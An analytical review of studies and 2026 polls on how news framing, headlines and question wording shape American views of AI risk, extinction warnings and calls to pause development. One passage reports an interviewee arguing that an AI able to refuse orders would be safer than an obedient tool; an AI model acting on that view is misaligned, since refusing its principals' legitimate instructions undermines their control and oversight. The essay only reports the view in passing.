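In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (October 2026), Anthis and colleagues had a computer group words that appear in similar contexts, whereas the researchers in the studies so far mostly decided what to count themselves. They used 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They discussed the resulting topics, such as "chips", "bias" and "existential risk", with AI professionals in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

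A topic such as "chips" isn't a frame in Entman's sense, since it includes no problem or remedy. It can become part of a frame when an entrepreneur links chips to a new industrial revolution, or when a critic links them to environmental damage.

The first dispute is over whether experts design what an AI system does or its abilities emerge from large amounts of data and computing power, sometimes to the developers' surprise. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the second view makes people fear AI as unpredictable and also encourages investors to fund more of it. This dispute therefore does not follow the familiar camps, since an accelerationist and someone who fears extinction may both hold the second view and disagree only about whether to welcome the technology. Anthis and colleagues also associate the "stochastic parrots" view with expert design, which is less convincing because a parrot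 also learns from examples.

The second dispute is about whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague. An interviewee identified as Sergio dismissed talk of AI coworkers as "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable description. Another, Raymond, described a chatbot as an "early proto-entity". He thought an AI that could refuse an order would be safer than an obedient tool, which malicious people could use for anything.

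On the third question, whether to slow down or speed up, interviewees tended to emphasise either the moral benefits or the moral risks, rarely both. They also struggled to say who was responsible for harm. They most often blamed the data, which understates the responsibility of developers and managers.

The study is good evidence that these disputes exist. But all the interviewees spoke English and had attended AI events on LinkedIn, and a single researcher coded what they said, so the study can't show how many people take each side.

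### Why moderate positions get less space

Anthis and colleagues think messages lose their qualifications as people pass them on. When a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly, others remember only the first claim, which may excite investors. Their best example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI could destroy humanity. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

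Publishers also have a commercial reason to prefer extremes. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who described the dominant stories about AI as polarised between threat and miracle cure. Chubb and colleagues conclude that stories about everyday uses get less coverage because they are less sensational and attract less attention and advertising revenue. This is informed opinion, since they didn't analyse any coverage.

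Roe and Perkins cite a count of coronavirus headlines from 2020, in which 52 per cent aimed to provoke negative feelings and 30 per cent positive ones. But a pandemic produces a lot of bad news, and the count doesn't measure which headlines readers preferred. A newspaper could test that by showing random groups of readers different headlines for the same article and comparing how many open it.

Moderate views also give reporters fewer occasions to write. A product launch, a resignation or a break-in happens on a particular day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, so on most days there is no news event to illustrate their view.

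Still, a fair amount of coverage is moderate. In the American sample, 49 per cent of articles emphasised one side but also mentioned the other, while 33 per cent mentioned only benefits or only costs. Everyday uses also got far more space than superintelligence. People who see only headlines probably see less of this moderation than people who read the articles.

### What counting articles leaves out

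All these samples end by September 2024, so they don't cover how journalists handled the warnings of September to November 2026. The link between sources and tone may have changed since then. In 2021 and 2022, articles that quoted only people invested in a product were mostly positive, but Dario Amodei now both sells AI and warns of disaster. A study of the 2026 warnings would need to record who gave each one, whether the reporter endorsed it or only reported it, and whether anyone asked for evidence. The last item would test Philip Ball's complaint that interviewers don't question the experts.

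Most content analyses also count every article once, whether a thousand people read it or a million. And they can't show what readers come to believe. Roe and Perkins suggest that alarming headlines may cause "unnecessary anxiety", but they didn't study any readers, and whether the anxiety is unnecessary depends on how dangerous AI is. If worry and alarming coverage rise together, the coverage may have worried people, or editors may be responding to readers who were already worried. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could also increase both. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign what people read and then ask what they think.

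## What experiments and polls show about the effect of frames

When researchers randomly assign people to read different articles about AI, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from the reading. Experiments of this kind have found that a text can change what people say about AI, at least for a few minutes. Polls can't isolate causes this way, but they cover the public more broadly. In the autumn of 2026, pollsters recorded what Americans thought while the warnings were most prominent.

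### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

A single sentence about AI's promise or danger does little to change support for developing it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which some Americans read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it would disrupt lives and might end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent after the frightening one and 58 per cent with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

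Whole articles had a larger effect. In May 2024 another American team gave 829 people a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and 877 people a similar article on its risks. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, people read either about lessons tailored to each student or about the risk that students might not learn to write. The table shows how far each group's average answer differed from the control group's on a scale from 1 to 7.

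| What participants rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |
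| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear effect | −0.22 |

The risks article moved opinion two to three times as far as the benefits article. But its shift of 0.67 is only about 11 per cent of the scale's length, so a typical reader became somewhat less keen on AI but did not come to oppose it. The identical figures for two separate questions may be a copying error in the published paper.

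People may give bad news more weight than good news, or they may already have heard about the benefits. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so the risks article may simply have been more convincing. That article was mostly about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, so the result applies more to immediate harms than to extinction. As with any emphasis frame, some of the change may also be a reasonable response to what readers learned.

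Part of the difference could also come from who was left in each group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. If the three groups started out the same size, more than a third of the people assigned an article dropped out. Those who stayed were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

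### Human-like language and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics of AI coverage often object to words such as "think" and "decide", which describe software as if it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words change readers' views of AI. The study recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test.

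Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that shops and streaming services use. Half read a version with human-like language, which described nobody as fully understanding how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

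Hou and colleagues report their results as *Bayes factors*:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect / probability of the results if there is none

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the results are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Someone who had thought an effect was as likely as not should now be about 83 per cent confident that there is one. Researchers can also invert the ratio to measure evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

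When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. Readers of the human-like version didn't blame developers any less for harm. This is evidence against the concern, raised by Philip Ball and by Nguyen and colleagues, that words such as "rogue" let companies escape responsibility. The test was indirect, though, because a neutral explanation of how software works is very different from a report on a break-in with a culprit to find. Wording may still affect other opinions. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording increased readers' trust in AI.

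To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading this "Doomsday" packet, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was.

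The packet's effect on fear of losing control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing could come from the change in questions. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, which makes that result more convincing. But they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

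### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the book with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience, in which 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event.

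Told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, these people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at an average of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it. The median rose much further, from 50 to 70 per cent, but only because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. About 61 per cent gave the same answer both times. A journalist could accurately report that the estimate rose by six points, that it rose by twenty, or that most people didn't change their answer.

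The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers plausibly moved more because the arguments were new to them, but too few experts changed their answers to support a conclusion.

Kestin and Soares write that the event "produced" the increases, but they had no control group of similar people who heard a different talk, perhaps by Andrew Ng, or simply answered the questions twice. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. The increase at Harvard may well be real, but the survey is weak evidence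 of how such a talk would affect the general public.

### Which messages people would act on

People can accept that a danger exists and do nothing about it, so Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

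Jobs were the top theme on average. The three messages about children also did very well and got similar scores, so the exact wording mattered less. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

This method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed a petition. Each theme had three messages, so one that did badly could lower the whole theme's ranking, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The team also had an interest in the result, since they want to mobilise the public against AI risks and argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to do it. The test is worth repeating now, because extinction may feel less abstract to people who followed the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

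A poll from the early summer of 2026 supports their view that people may not act on what they believe. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. It is unfair to say they "don't care", because a voter who can't pay her rent may care a great deal about extinction and still name the cost of living and health care.

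### How long effects last, and what competing frames do

All these researchers questioned participants soon after the reading or the talk, when its effect was probably strongest. Participants were also more attentive than people usually are to the news. At home, many of them would have read only the headline. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine questions about the texts wrong.

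But people also hear similar messages repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that the 0.67 shift from the risks article halves every ten days. After a month, about 0.08 remains. If someone reads a similar article every week and the effects add up, the shift grows to about 1.7 just after each article. A single-session experiment may therefore overstate the lasting effect of one article and understate the effect of a year of coverage. Researchers could test this by questioning the same participants again some weeks later.

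A larger problem is that participants in experiments usually see only one side, while the public hears several. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames using arguments for and against limiting a city's growth. An argument that people found strong changed opinions when they read it alone, but when they read strong arguments on both sides, the effects roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument didn't help it much, and a weak argument against a strong one could backfire. In later experiments Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages in time. Many people then favored the argument they had heard most recently, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

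In September 2026 an American could hear Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" and Donald Trump's "hoax" in the same news bulletin. Experiments with one-sided articles probably exaggerate how much either statement would sway someone who heard both. But competing frames cancel out only when people find them about equally strong. If most people find Hubinger more convincing than Trump, the warnings will still have an effect. Few researchers have tested frames about AI against each other.

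No published experiment seems to have tested the message that AI is hype. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest, as it tested different ways to define AI. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI finds patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as sentient. But a reader could accept either definition without concluding that companies exaggerate or becoming less worried.

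In a direct experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read an essay by Gary Marcus or by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a warning like Coxon's, both an essay and a warning, or neither. They should ask about capability and danger separately, because readers may conclude both that AI is weaker than advertised and that the companies are more dangerous. Participants could also guess how well current models do on tasks that researchers have already tested. Comparing the guesses with the actual results would show whether the message makes people better informed or only more dismissive.

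### One poll result, two headlines

Polls from autumn 2026 show how much results depend on how the question and the report are worded. Between 13 and 15 September, the research company Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate.

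Of the Americans polled, 63 per cent chose one of the three answers that acknowledge a risk, and 37 per cent chose one of the two strongest. One editor can write "Most Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity" and another "Only 37 per cent see a significant risk". A third could write that 63 per cent *don't* consider the risk significant, since the share outside the two strongest answers happens to be 63 per cent as well. All three headlines would be accurate. This is an equivalency frame of the kind Kahneman and Tversky studied.

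The real headlines used the larger figure, and some went beyond it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". "Fear" goes slightly further than that, since people can see a risk without being afraid of it. Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* goes much further, because someone who ticks "moderate risk" in an online survey may not be worried at all.

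Other pollsters' results stop looking contradictory when the strongest answers are separated from the milder ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, reports that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were very concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

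| Poll in 2026 | Strong answer | Strong and milder answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | 37% (significant risk or almost certain) | 63% (at least a moderate risk) |
| Quinnipiac, September | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (very or somewhat concerned) |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | 33% (high risk of extinction) | Not reported |

The shares giving the three strong answers are within five points of one another, although the questions differ. Together they suggest that about a third of Americans take the risk of extinction very seriously and another quarter to a third take it somewhat seriously. In the October poll, people were far more likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) than of extinction. Respondents could rate every danger as high, so they didn't have to choose between fear of extinction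 and fear about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little sign that the first reduces the second.

Poll results also depend on what the question asks about. In the same October poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but only 49 per cent called it bad for them personally. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurts privacy outnumbered those who thought it helps by 50 points. The gap was only 5 points when the question was about people's daily lives. Campaigners and companies can therefore make voters seem more or less opposed to AI by choosing which subject to ask about.

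### "Pause", "slow down" and "stop"

Americans also seem to disagree with themselves about how fast AI should develop, depending on which options they get.

| Poll | What people could choose or say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue, because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including to stop until safety can be evaluated and to slow down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
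| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down is a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports those from AP-NORC. Support for a pause in Politico's poll was 18 points higher than support for stopping in Quinnipiac's, although Quinnipiac's option, stopping until safety can be evaluated, also describes a pause. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac also offered "slow down", which was the most popular choice. When the only choices are pausing and carrying on, people who would prefer a slowdown have to pick the one closer to their view,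 and many apparently pick the pause. Politico's wording also mentioned the benefits of continuing, which may have led some people to choose that instead.

The conditions stated in a poll question also matter. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it had an interest in such results. Its respondents could also support both policies, whereas Quinnipiac's had to choose one.

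CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) sums up its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. That is also the best summary of the other polls. Most Americans want slower development, a large minority would halt it at least for a while, and few want it to go faster. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll in which even 2024 Trump voters were more likely to want a pause (44 per cent) than to want development to continue (40 per cent). Trump published his "hoax" message while Public First was conducting the poll, so the results are weak evidence of whether he changed his supporters' minds.

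### Safety against competition

When pollsters set safety against competition, most people choose safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of other countries. AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

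These questions make safety an easy choice, because hardly anyone is against developing AI "safely and responsibly" and respondents didn't have to give anything up for it. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent still agreed. But 77 per cent of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most of them saw slower development as a benefit.

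Supporters of the race argument would say that the real choice is between a slower America and a more powerful China. A fair poll would ask one random group whether they still want a one-year delay if it means that Chinese companies will have the best AI, and another whether they still want to win the race if it means a higher chance of losing control of AI. Comparing the answers would show how much support each side loses when the question states the downside.

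### Distrust of companies, and whether people think AI is overhyped

Most Americans distrust the companies that build AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the companies' leaders and 29 per cent had not much, while 3 per cent trusted them a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Trippenbach and colleagues found less distrust in June 2025, before the alarm of 2026. In their survey of five Western countries, 42 per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. But the surveys' questions and countries differ too much to show that trust has fallen.

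Distrust doesn't lead most people to dismiss the warnings as marketing. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent shared the critics' view that these leaders are trying to make their products look powerful or important. People can also distrust a chief executive for selling a product that he believes might kill everyone.

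No major poll of Americans from these months seems to have included a direct question about whether AI is overhyped. The marketing question is the nearest substitute, but it measures beliefs about the motives behind the warnings. A person may think the warnings are advertising and still expect AI to do great damage. In the poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing. The reported results don't show how many people gave both answers, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 26 per cent.

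Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests that they were not disappointed by its progress. But only 34 per cent in the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. Many Americans seem unimpressed by the promised benefits and worried about the dangers, whereas accelerationists are excited by the benefits and unworried by the dangers. To find out how these views combine, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether companies exaggerate what AI can do, how dangerous they think it is, and whether they expect it to improve.

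### What changed after July 2026

Much of the concern in September's polls predated that month's warnings. In an NBC News poll conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026). In the yearly survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University, Americans, especially young adults, viewed AI less favourably in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

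The best comparisons, which use the same question before and after July, show little movement. In September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since March. But its September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is roughly 4 points, more than the 3-point rise. Neither question was about extinction, the subject on which the news had changed most, so fear of extinction may have risen much more.

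Even a clear rise would have several possible causes, because the break-ins, the insiders' warnings, the election campaign and the news coverage all came within a few months. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news about companies calling for a slowdown. Some of them may have become more worried because the coverage was dramatic, and others because a real attack had happened, but polls can't separate these groups.

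It would help to survey the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the break-in two days after the second round ended, which makes that round a nearly ideal baseline. If the Center surveys the same people again and asks which news they followed, it can check whether those who changed their minds read more alarming coverage than those who didn't. This still wouldn't prove that the coverage caused the change, because people who are already worried seek out such coverage.

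### Why Americans worry more than most of the world

According to the Russian news site The Insider, a survey by Gallup and Microsoft in 37 countries found that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Anxiety was also high in other Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. Gallup calls this the paradox of the worried West, and its researcher Pablo Diego-Rosell says nobody can yet explain it.

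404 Media suggests that Americans may be reacting to AI companies' constant statements that their technology could wipe out life on Earth. That would be a nationwide framing effect, and it fits the more negative coverage that Piper and Pearman found in North America. But it doesn't obviously explain the results in Egypt or Palestine, and Western countries differ from the rest in many other ways, such as how secure people feel in their jobs and how much they expect technology to improve their lives.

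The survey also found that people who use AI more often tend to trust its answers more and to be more optimistic about its future. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, but it is just as possible that people who already like AI use it more. An experiment could help show which explanation is right by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access and some training, then comparing their opinions with the other half's a few months later.
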